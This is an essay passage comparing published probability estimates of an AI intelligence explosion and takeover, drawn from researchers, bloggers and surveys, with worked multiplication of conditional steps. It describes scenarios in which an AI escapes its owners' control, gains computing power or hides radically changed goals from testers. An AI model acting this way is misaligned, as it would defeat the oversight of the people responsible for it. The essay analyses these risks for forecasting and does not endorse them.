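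A commenter noticed that the answer depended on the number of steps. If Nielsen had added the step "the machines care about the physical world" and given it the same 20% to 90% range as the last step, the bottom of the overall range would have fallen to a fifth of its value. Nielsen replied that splitting a step can't change its probability, because the probabilities of the parts must multiply to the original figure. Both were right, since the extra step doesn't change the true probability but does change the estimate of anyone who habitually gives every step the same range.

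### Checking the result

Someone who finds the low and moderate forecasters equally credible should average their totals, which gives 3.5%. Averaging their inputs first and then multiplying gives only 1.7%, because it treats doubts about one condition as unrelated to doubts about the others. To get a weighted average of the totals below 1%, a person must give the moderate forecaster less than a 12% chance of being right.

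The argument behind a very low estimate might also be wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the low forecaster's reasoning is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the event has a 5% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.18% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.66%. About three-quarters of that comes from the 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong.

A forecast can get most of its inputs right and still be far off because of one. Comparisons with other forecasts can show where mistakes are likely. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts of when AI would transform the world. Both forecasts were close on company spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved by 200% a year, much faster than either had assumed.

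Many rulers and states have had large technological leads, but none has controlled the whole Earth. That record supports a low starting probability of control for any would-be conqueror. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can copy itself and is further ahead of every human opponent than any state has been ahead of its rivals.

Five conditions at 39% each give a total below 1%, so a total that low doesn't require an extreme view of any one condition. Yudkowsky's warning applies here because someone could reach a very low number simply by being unsure five times. A low figure needs a specific reason to expect failure even after the AI has met all the other conditions. Nielsen gave an example of such a reason when a commenter asked about Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in space. We can be nearly certain that no teapot orbits Saturn, because only a few spacecraft have gone there and their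 engineers would have noticed the extra weight. For AI, the best available reasons are that knowledge leaks between companies, factories take time to build, and developers can partly shape what an AI wants. These can support a low figure for control, but much less firmly than the evidence against the teapot, because nobody knows nearly as much about what a vastly superhuman AI could do.

A single number also doesn't show how widely reasonable answers vary. Setting each of the five inputs independently to its low or moderate value gives 32 possible totals. They average 1.7%, but 15 are below 1% and two are above 5%. In the discussion of *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a request that Yudkowsky's institute put numbers on its argument, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he thought a formal version would give a range too broad to support either confidence in disaster or complacency.

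Readers tend to remember only the headline figure. Newspapers reported that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the forecasters "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

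## Published estimates, low and moderate, and what separates them

Hardly anyone has published a probability for the whole event, from automated AI research to lasting control of everything within reach. People have given figures for one part of it, such as how quickly a human-level AI would surpass all humans, or for a different event, such as human extinction. Someone who gives 1% and someone who gives 20% might therefore agree on the probability of the whole event.

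### Low estimates

In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, who wrote *What To Do*, asked a series of AI researchers the same questions, including how likely a human-level AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, within days or within five years. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, who chaired the computer science department at Rutgers University, answered "epsilon (essentially zero)" for hours and days, and 1% for five years. He also gave epsilon as the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction.

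Littman thought intelligence depends on trying things in the real world and seeing what works, so an AI could not improve much by examining itself. Five years would at least leave time for some experiments. A reader objected that a dangerous machine would only have to be good at physics and engineering, and cited protein folding as a problem it could solve by computation. AlphaFold's later success gives both views some support, since it predicts protein structures without new experiments but learned from structures that people had already measured.

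Abram Demski, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, answered the same questions in 2012. Without more processing power, he thought, an AI had almost no chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years. If it could copy itself or get more processing power in some other way, he gave it a 1% chance within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. Yet he put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI at only about 0.1%, starting from this product:

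0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

Demski multiplied the chances that the AI has long-term goals of its own, that nobody has taught it to get along with people, that it finds spare computing power online, that its goal is very bad for humans, and that it has no equally capable rivals. He then rounded the result up to allow for other routes. He had at first included an extra factor of 0.1 by mistake, so the published answer was ten times too small until a reader noticed. He also worried that he had just looked for factors that would lower the risk and multiplied them together.

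Littman and Demski both put the probability of extinction at 0.1% or less, though Demski's estimate for rapid improvement could be 90 times Littman's. Demski doubted that people would lose control of an AI. He expected it to adjust its goals when people punished bad behaviour, provided they did so while it was still too simple to hide those goals. He admitted that these were significant assumptions.

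A LessWrong commenter from the same period thought the most likely cause of a sudden explosion was that P = NP and someone would find a practical algorithm. The commenter gave P = NP about a 1% chance. If that route accounts for more than half the probability of a sudden explosion, the total is below about 2%. Paul Christiano, replying in the same discussion, was even more confident that P ≠ NP, but he didn't think this would make an explosion difficult.

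Robin Hanson's estimate depends on the scenario. In an early LessWrong discussion, one participant reported that Hanson gave about a 1% chance that an AI would rapidly improve itself and destroy the world. Another said this estimate covered only AI built by a very small group, and that his estimate for all existential risk from AI was between 1% and 50%.

In 2023 Hanson considered a scenario in which one project's AI suddenly grows powerful and develops radically different goals without its owners noticing. He gave this a "much less than one percent" chance. It would require three things he thinks are rare: an unusually large jump in technology, a technology that improves many abilities at once, and a project that keeps something powerful secret for a long time.

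Some sceptics decline to give a number. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote in September 2026 that complete human extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he thought AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure were worth debating. He expects AI to become superhuman in more fields like mathematics but to remain weak at intuition and creativity. He also expects human decisions about building models and allocating resources to keep slowing progress.

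### Moderate and high estimates

In 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that those systems build smarter ones that do. He expected almost all of the risk to come within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He also gave an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow ruins its future within those ten years. Any of these figures could be quoted as his "probability of doom".

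Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would raise the 15% to 50%. Because he expects a gradual takeoff, much of his 22% probably comes from takeovers in which no single AI becomes far more capable than the others.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that could fit a century of technological progress into one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, a 50% chance that it takes less than ten, and a 75% chance that it takes less than 50.

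He also gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He would raise that to 50% if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. He calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model, because it could stall for lack of compute or "go vertical".

In the most widely reported recent estimate, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but is concerned about later systems that could improve themselves. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

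Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

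Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2011 estimate of more than 10% looks mild beside his later views. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes its argument. The claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, which they hope governments will prevent.

| Person and date | Event | Figure | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littman, 2011–2012 | Human-level AI becomes massively superhuman within five years | 1% | Acceleration and room to improve |
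| Demski, 2012 | The same, if the AI can get more processing power | 90% | Acceleration and room to improve |
| Demski, 2012 | Badly designed human-level AI causes extinction | 0.1% | Control, with or without an explosion |
| LessWrong commenter, 2010–2011 | Sudden explosion | Below about 2% (implied) | Automation, acceleration and room to improve |
| Hanson, 2023 | One project's AI suddenly grows and escapes control | Much less than 1% | All except durability |
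| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover by any route | 22% | Automation and control |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI that can fit a century of progress into a year, within ten years of AI that can do most knowledge work | 50% | Acceleration and room to improve |
| Alexander, 2026 | First unstoppable AI wants to eliminate humanity | 20% | Part of control |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% | None exactly, since it is about extinction |
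| Yudkowsky, 2011 | Badly designed AI wipes out humanity | More than 10% | None exactly, since it is about extinction |

To compare an estimate of AI takeover by any route with an estimate for this event, we have to multiply it by the share of takeovers in which one AI gains control through an intelligence explosion, and then by the chance that its control lasts and spreads. If that share is 50% and that chance is 80%, Christiano's 22% becomes 8.8%. If they are 10% and 25%, it becomes 0.55%, so a person could accept his estimate and still think this event is unlikely.

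### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey with a direct question about an intelligence explosion. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered the survey. Some of them were asked how likely it was that an argument for such an explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

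The median answer from 299 people was between 41% and 60%. Other questions asked what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years and 80% within 30 years. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The typical researcher thus took the argument seriously but thought a very fast explosion unlikely.

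These answers depend heavily on wording. One group gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance of the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

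Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

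Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. *TasteVal*'s results a year later suggest that AI was catching up on at least part of that skill.

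A forecast is easier to check when it concerns a specific near-term change. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who gave a high probability would lose credibility if AI reached that level and progress stayed near its old pace. No comparable test will be available soon for a forecast about extinction.

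### Changing one condition at a time

Littman and Alexander both estimated how fast AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman. Littman gave a 1% chance of this happening within five years. Alexander gave 25% for two years and 50% for ten, which implies about 40% for five. Their definitions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a 40-fold gap.

Littman's dates for human-level AI imply a probability of about 85% for automation by 2106, and 95% seems a fair extension of Alexander's. Neither gave a figure for one AI taking control after an explosion, so the table uses the low forecaster's 5% for Littman and 12% for Alexander. The 12% is Alexander's 20% for hostile aims multiplied by an assumed 60% chance that one system gets a decisive lead. The durability figures come from the low and moderate forecasters. The table starts at 0.02%, the result using Littman's figures, and each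 later row replaces one more of them with Alexander's.

| Condition | Littman | Alexander | Littman's total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 85% | 95% | 0.02% |
| Acceleration and room to improve, within five years | 1% | 40% | 0.95% |
| Control | 5% | 12% | 2.3% |
| Durability | 50% | 80% | 3.6% |

Acceleration and room to improve account for most of the difference between the estimates. If Littman changed only his 1% to 40%, his total would rise from 0.02% to 0.85%. This conclusion depends on the assumed 5% for control. If he thought even a massively superhuman AI had only a 0.1% chance of taking control, disagreement about control would matter more than disagreement about speed. But his remark that people's stupidity was more likely than clever machines to bring down society suggests that he didn't expect such machines to exist.

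Littman's argument about experiments has held up well for periods of hours or days, because training a new model still takes weeks or months. It gives much less support to his 1% estimate for five years. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI could run many experiments in that time without building laboratories or waiting for living things to grow. His argument is stronger for skills such as running a factory or winning a war, which an AI would have to practise in the outside world.

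A similar exercise for Hanson leads back to the question of control. If his three rare features (a large jump, improvement in many abilities at once, and secrecy) are independent and each has a 20% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8%. But AI now clearly improves many abilities at once, so that feature's chance rises to 100%. Secrecy also looks more plausible than it did. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could greatly speed up AI research for internal use. If secrecy has a 50% chance and a large jump still has a 20% chance, the combined chance is 10%.

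But Hanson also doubts that an AI's goals would change radically and that owners who tested it heavily would miss the change. If each has a 30% chance, the total falls to 0.9%. Hanson could therefore accept that AI is a far broader technology than he expected and still keep his estimate below 1%. To raise his estimate much further, someone would have to show that training and testing are unreliable in the most powerful systems.

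### Disagreements about facts and about method

Alexander's main uncertainty is how fast AI would improve if research talent became abundant while compute stayed scarce. He says nobody knows. Researchers could measure this elasticity, and Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it.

Another factual dispute is over r, the returns to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence on compute mixed. A few years of data from automated laboratories could change the minds of both sceptics who expect r to fall quickly and believers who expect it to stay high.

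Better data on r would do little to settle Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky, because the two trust different kinds of evidence. Hanson compares AI with earlier technologies and asks how often those technologies have behaved as the scenario requires. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that science advances by explaining how things work, and that AI's resemblance to past technologies is not a good reason to expect the same pattern again.

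Neither method has a clearly better record on AI. Hanson's forecasts for human-level AI were far too slow, but he has so far been right that the lead would be shared. Yudkowsky took rapid progress seriously very early but underestimated how much hardware and how many people the leading projects would need.

People also disagree about what probability to start from before looking at the evidence. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one side argues that anyone reasonably uncertain should give at least a 1% chance to artificial superintelligence arriving within five years. The other replies that the starting probability for any one decade should be far below 1%. Over 80 years, 1% every five years adds up to 15%, while 0.5% per decade adds up to 4%. That gap mattered when there was little evidence, but measurements of AI's research skills should now count for much more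 than either starting probability.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* (From the New World) defends very low estimates by pointing out that 20 coins have only about a one-in-a-million chance of all landing heads. Someone who gave every imaginable outcome at least a 1% chance would be badly wrong about the coins. The comparison works only if the steps to a takeover are as independent as coin tosses, and they probably aren't.

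People's own fields affect their estimates too. Littman used robots to demonstrate learning algorithms, and after every demonstration someone asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He admitted that this influenced his answers, and he thought such surveys revealed more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

### Who has changed their mind

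Hinton is the best-known person to have changed his mind. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought AI would not surpass people for 30 to 50 years or longer, but no longer thought so. The abilities of large language models persuaded him, along with the fact that identical digital copies can share what each one learns. Both are stronger evidence about how soon AI might surpass people and how fast it might improve than about whether it would seize power.

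Hinton co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper with Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of Littman's field, reinforcement learning. They argue that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one, but they don't put a probability on it. They also list reasons it might do less harm than people fear. For example, scientific experiments and supply chains take time, and technology might spread quickly enough for other groups to keep the leader in check.

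Others have become more sceptical or remained sceptical. Demski's 2012 estimate of 0.1% was much lower than his earlier ones. Hanson's 2023 estimate was below the 1% people had previously attributed to him, but the two scenarios differ enough that he may not have changed his mind. He reportedly said he would pay more attention to AI if a monologue with itself helped it do useful tasks better. Reasoning models now do this routinely, so by his own test he has some reason to reconsider.

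Surveys suggest that researchers changed their minds more readily about when human-level AI would arrive than about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Between 2022 and 2023, their average forecast for human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. Their median answer on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct stayed in the same band in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of them apparently thought better chatbots meant that human-level AI would arrive sooner but had little bearing on what would happen afterward. Nobody has repeated this comparison since AI began to write most of the code at leading companies, so it doesn't show what researchers think of that development.

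According to Axios, Christiano wrote in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they built it before alignment became more robust. This is hard to compare with his earlier estimate of 22%, because it assumes that alignment doesn't improve, while the estimate allowed for people's efforts to prevent a takeover.

### The people who publish numbers

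People who think an AI takeover is absurd rarely publish a low estimate such as 0.01%. Those who do publish estimates have usually spent a long time thinking about AI risk, and in a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about it tended to give higher figures. The survey doesn't show whether thinking about the risk raises people's estimates or whether people who are already worried choose to think about it more.

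Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They had found some of the people to invite by searching for papers that used phrases such as "intelligence explosion", so their sample is good for finding arguments but poor for estimating what share of researchers holds each view.

Selection also differs between companies and universities. People who believe strongly in rapid progress are more likely to join a leading AI company, where managers encourage them to discuss it. One academic told Field and colleagues that raising the subject at a university could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot", so some academics may keep high estimates to themselves. Interconnects argues that a "religious energy" at work distorts company researchers' views, but concedes that many of them forecast AI's abilities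 better than outsiders did. That record is a good reason to listen to them about the next generation of models, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge whether an AI could defeat every government.

People can also keep a published estimate when their own reasoning seems to support a different one. Alexander gives a 40% chance of a well-designed pause in AI development before AI becomes unstoppable, and notes that this seems to require lowering his overall probability of doom from 20% to about 12%. He keeps 20%, partly because a pause might only delay the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer. He admits he may also be attached to a round number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

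Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks people at AI companies should stop publishing such numbers. When an expert says "10%", the public assumes the figure came from data or a tested model, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI or built a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the missing data, and the warning applies equally to Littman's "epsilon" and to Lambert's judgement that extinction is too unlikely to discuss. Without the numbers, these opinions would sound less precise, but it would also be harder to see that Littman and Alexander disagree mostly about speed, while Hanson's main doubts are about control.
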